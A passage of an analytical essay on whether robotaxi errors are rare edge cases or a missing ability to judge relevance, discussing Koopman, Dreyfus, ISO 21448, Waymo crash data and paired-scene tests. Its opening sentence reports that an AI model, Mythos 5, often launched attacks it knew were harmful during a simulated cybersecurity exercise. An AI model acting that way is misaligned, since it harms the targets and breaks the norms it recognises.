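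Assistants should have an advantage, because the model that reasons about a norm usually also chooses the action, and many of the norms that govern their work are written down. Yet in the simulated cybersecurity exercise described earlier, Mythos 5 often launched attacks that it recognised as harmful when asked. It made the right prediction and knew the relevant norm. A firewall that blocked every address outside the exercise would have stopped those attacks without relying on either.

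## Rare cases or a missing ability

Robotaxi companies and their supporters often call a misreading an edge case, meaning a rare situation that the software has not yet learned to handle. If they are right, misreadings should become rarer as fleets collect more data. Critics reply that such errors recur because machines cannot judge which facts matter, in which case new misreadings will keep replacing the old ones.

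The edge-case argument has three premises:

1. Misreadings happen in rare situations.
2. Developers can collect or simulate enough of those situations.
3. Training on a situation removes the error.

### Rare on the road or rare in the data

Tech Brew, which interviewed people in the industry in February 2026, points out that many robotaxi mishaps, including those around school buses, aren't edge cases because the situations are fairly common. NHTSA said in a July 2026 letter that emergency scenes aren't rare either.

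In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, however common it is elsewhere. High-visibility vests are common, but a company that keeps its test cars away from construction zones will record few of them. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

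This definition makes the first premise more plausible but harder to test. Koopman holds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, so no mistake could count against the premise. The definition also does little to explain why mistakes happen. For example, the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall appeared after the company changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions, and nothing in the recall filing indicates that buses had become rarer in the data.

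Sometimes the car already has the information it needs. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (Missy Cummings, IEEE Spectrum, 2023) reports that the software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected laser data that located it correctly. More recordings of articulated buses might have improved the estimate, but using the laser data would have improved it too.

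Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, call this kind of error an "unknown known" because the vehicle has the right information but doesn't use it. They also point out that engineers can be familiar with a situation that is unknown to their model. Waymo's engineers know what a stop arm means, so a failure to foresee school buses doesn't explain the difficulty with them.

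### Too many kinds to collect

Koopman accepts that many individual situations are rare but denies that developers can collect them all. He expects driving to have a heavy tail, which means that there are so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a large risk. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that situations of kind $i$ occur at random, $r_i$ times per mile on average. After a fleet has driven $M$ miles, it meets kinds it has never met before at a rate of

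$$R(M) = \sum_i r_i\, e^{-r_i M}$$

per mile, because $e^{-r_i M}$ is the chance that kind $i$ has not come up yet. The table compares two invented worlds. In both, a new fleet meets an unfamiliar situation about once every 1,000 miles. The 271 million miles are what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Kinds of rare situation | Each kind occurs once in | Kinds still unseen after 271 million miles | Miles between new kinds by then |
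|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 million miles | 7% | 15,000 |
| 10 million | 10 billion miles | 97% | 1,030 |

Collecting data works well in the first world and achieves almost nothing in the second, although both fleets would have the same early experience. Nobody outside the companies can tell which world is closer to reality, but a company could find out by tracking how quickly its cars meet new kinds of situation.

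Koopman thinks the number of kinds is practically infinite, because ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a car should do. Even the 24 yes-or-no conditions in ContextVLM, the system described earlier for recognising rain, tunnels and roadworks, allow nearly 17 million combinations, though many of these could never occur. Collection is also wasteful, since less than 1 per cent of the data gathered by the robotaxi company Motional's fleet is helpful, as its chief executive, Laura Major, said in January 2026.

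The calculation assumes that software has to learn each kind separately. If lessons from one kind carried over to others, a fleet would not need to encounter them all. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old with about six hours of lessons can handle unfamiliar situations by reasoning about them. This overstates what six hours of lessons can do, because the teenager also has 16 years of experience with people and objects, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Still, people clearly don't need a separate lesson for every kind of situation, so the second premise depends on how well software can transfer what it learns.

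The evidence for the third premise, that training on a situation removes the error, is mixed. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from software trained end to end, though he calls this speculation. Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway lanes again a few months after an update meant to prevent it. But Waymo reported no school-bus citations between March and November 2026, and leading chatbots now correctly answer the question about walking to the car wash. Developers can often fix a known error, but a chatbot that answers a famous question correctly may still get less familiar ones wrong.

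### Dreyfus and the frame problem

The critics' argument is older than self-driving cars. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem as a technical difficulty in logic. A program that reasons from written statements needs a statement that moving a block changes its position. It also needs statements that the block keeps its colour, that the other blocks stay where they are, and so on for every action and every fact. Logicians found ways to avoid writing all this out. Philosophers then took up the broader problem of how a system can pick out the relevant facts without first checking everything it knows.

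The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made relevance central to his criticism of AI, beginning with a 1972 book. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column in Communications of the ACM, summarises his argument. Dreyfus held that human experts don't act by following known rules. Even when they can state a rule, they can't say how they recognise that it applies to the situation in front of them. Many of his opponents thought the programs of the time just needed more rules and facts. The edge-case argument has the same form, with data in place of rules.

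The column extends the criticism to neural networks and concludes that humans are "context sensitive, machines context free". It uses "frame problem" loosely to mean any failure in a setting that differs from the training setting. The conclusion rests on three claims, which hold to different degrees for current models.

Language models have undermined the column's first claim, that human context consists largely of things too obvious to state, so nobody can write them down as rules for a machine. Nobody gave the models a rule that a car must be present to be washed, yet the internal states of two models showed whether that requirement applied. Dreyfus's point about relevance holds up better, because models often had the fact but gave it too little weight. Even this weakness is a matter of degree, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters on CORE-100, the test of unstated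 requirements.

A trained network's connections stay fixed, but its behaviour depends on the input. Fixed internal rules therefore don't necessarily stop it from adapting to a new situation, contrary to the second claim. In Heng's experiment, adding one sentence corrected a model's answers without retraining. The Alpamayo-1.5 driving model adapted much less well, often planning a path into an obstacle it had mentioned.

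The third claim, that a network can't detect a situation it can't handle and warn somebody, was too strong. The Waymo car in Austin sent the right question about the school bus. Still, Koopman considers detecting when to send a question a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

The column recommends leaving judgements about context to people, but people may have the ability that machines lack and still misread a situation. In the column's main example, from August 2021 during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, an algorithm marked a car as a likely suicide bomber's, and a human operator authorised a drone strike that killed a family. According to the column, the operator had a doubt but no time to resolve it. In Austin, too, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer and five human drivers passed the bus.

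Cummings makes a similar case from her experience as an adviser to NHTSA. She argues that neither language models nor driving software can "understand" a situation or the unobserved factors a person would consider. She writes that both guess what comes next, relying heavily on recent words or actions. Her description fits later evidence that driving models rely too much on their own recent motion.

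Her claim that probabilities can't replace judgement is less convincing. She illustrates it with a crash in June 2022, when a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn and then stopped in the middle of the junction because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the robotaxi. But the robotaxi's mistakes were to give a high probability to a physically impossible turn and to stop in the path of a car that might go straight on. Better probabilities and penalties would have corrected both, as in the calculations for flashing red lights. However, no calculation can include a possibility that the software doesn't represent.

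### Functional insufficiency

Safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency", which avoids the question of whether a machine understands anything. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it in ISO 21448 as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. In the first case, the design leaves out something it should cover, as when Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers. In the second, the design covers it but the system doesn't perform well enough, as when a car recognises construction zones unreliably. A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor.

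A functional insufficiency can have no effect until particular features of a scene, called triggering conditions, activate it. A car that can't tell a waiting bus from one trying to pull out may drive safely for months until it encounters a bus loading children. The standard also covers remote assistance when it can affect a vehicle's decisions and create a hazard, so it applies to the wrong answer in Austin.

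NHTSA's use of the phrase matters because it assigns responsibility. Calling an error a "functional insufficiency" rather than an "edge case" attributes it to the system, even if every part works as designed, instead of to unusual circumstances. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also reads the letter as contrasting the two terms. Rarity still counts under ISO 21448, which allows a developer to set an acceptable level of risk, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. A company could therefore admit an insufficiency and argue that it seldom matters. NHTSA rejected that defence in advance by denying that emergency scenes are rare.

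The incidents partly support NHTSA's position. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March 2026 in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car. In one case, the worker was a police officer on the way to a mass shooting. In June, another officer moved a Waymo blocking the way to a gas explosion.

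However, the term doesn't settle the dispute, because a shortage of training data and a general inability to judge relevance would both count as functional insufficiencies. NHTSA told developers that they must fix the problem, though its letter specified no penalties if they didn't. The agency did not endorse any theory of the cause.

### A low crash rate and repeated misreadings

Waymo's cars don't crash a lot, though we might expect them to if they lacked an important ability. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covers its driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

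| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32 per cent of them go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

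The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar result with its own method. Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all the crashes counted was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate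 was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

The analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and its crash reports. The other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates. The study also ends before the school-bus and freeway incidents that led to Waymo's recalls.

Most of those incidents would not have affected the figures anyway. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, so a car that passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone, or delays an ambulance, still adds crash-free miles to the total. The closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 caused no collisions, and they happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

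Even a misreading that injured people could go unnoticed in the average crash rate. At the published rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over 271 million miles, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. If a fault around school buses had caused ten more, it would have been a scandal, but the reduction would only have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent.

Waymo argues that its crash rates would be higher if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people face. The argument is right for situations that often lead to crashes, and it counts heavily against the view that machines are "context free". It is much weaker when a wrong action usually causes no crash. Koopman objects that "getting lucky doesn't scale", because as the fleet grows, the same error will eventually happen when a child is in the way.

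The cars' crash record also reflects the work of their remote assistants. Koopman calls current robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human drivers, and thinks they could not provide a general service without human help. A low crash rate therefore can't show how much of the judgement comes from the software.

### What would measure the ability

One way to look for ambiguity is to compare different models' ratings of the same scene. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, March 2026) compared three models on 16 seven-second scenes from real city driving, all with pedestrians close to the car. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat received a written description of the car's motion, nearby objects, the road and the weather. A version of GPT-4o that accepts images also received the pictures. Each model rated the risk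 from 0 to 6 and named its main cause, using fixed numerical codes.

The researchers used one score to measure how much the models disagreed on four things: how severe the risk was, whether it was high, how much evidence they cited and which cause they put first. Disagreement was low in five scenes, moderate in six and high in five. The model with pictures gave higher ratings and called more scenes high-risk. All three models named pedestrians most often as the main danger. The second most common choice was rear-end collisions for DeepSeek-Chat, conflicts from the side for GPT-4o mini and dense traffic for the model with pictures.

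Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the scenes. They had no correct answers to compare with the ratings, so they can't establish this. One model may have been wrong, and the model with pictures had more information than the others. The study shows that the choice of model affects the warning a driver would get, but it doesn't show which model judges relevance best. Sixteen scenes and three older models are also too few for a general conclusion.

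A better test would change one fact in a scene and check whether the action changes. Koopman describes two scenes that would make a good pair. In one, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds a pole with a stop sign on it, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and the decisive fact is whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

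The test also needs changes that should make no difference. Putting a high-visibility jacket on the person beside the fixed sign would catch a car that uses the jacket as a shortcut for "construction worker". The score could be calculated like selectivity in the paired tests for assistants, by taking how often the car switches to the new right action when a decisive fact changes and subtracting how often it abandons the right action when an irrelevant fact changes. A car that reacts equally to every change would score zero.

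Test designers could base their pairs on the four dimensions of scenario understanding that Sohn and colleagues propose, which are semantic, spatial, temporal and physical. The stop signs differ semantically, in what an object is. Other pairs could differ spatially, in where an ambulance is, temporally, in how long ago an officer gave a signal, or physically, in how deep the water on a road is. The water scenes would need a clue to the depth, such as a partly covered kerb, or no car could pass the test.

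CausalDriveBench, the benchmark of road-scene questions described earlier, contains part of such a test. For some questions that change a fact in the scene, Chembu and colleagues provide a path the car could take under the new conditions. They measure the average distance between that path and the one the model plans. This comparison is necessary because a model can answer a question correctly without changing its driving. But the reference paths cover only changes that call for different behaviour, so they can't show whether a model reacts to irrelevant changes. Distance is also an imperfect score, since a car may have several safe ways to respond.

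A model that judged relevance well would respond mainly to the meaning of written reasoning. The driving model AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any written reasoning than on what the reasoning meant, which is the pattern a paired test should catch. Manalu and colleagues found this on a second set of driving scenes too, so the result was not specific to the first.

Paired scenes could also help settle the dispute. Developers would train a system on pairs with some kinds of context, such as school buses and construction zones, and test it on kinds left out of its training, such as police officers and floods. If scores rose only for the kinds in training, more data would fix known errors but would not teach the system to handle new ones. If scores also rose for the other kinds, the system would have learned something general about which facts matter, and it would not need to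 encounter every rare case on the road. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces work on national competency standards for automated vehicles, which will have to be objective enough to satisfy American vehicle-safety law. A set of pairs with agreed right actions could meet that requirement, provided that the regulator kept the scenes secret from the companies it tested.
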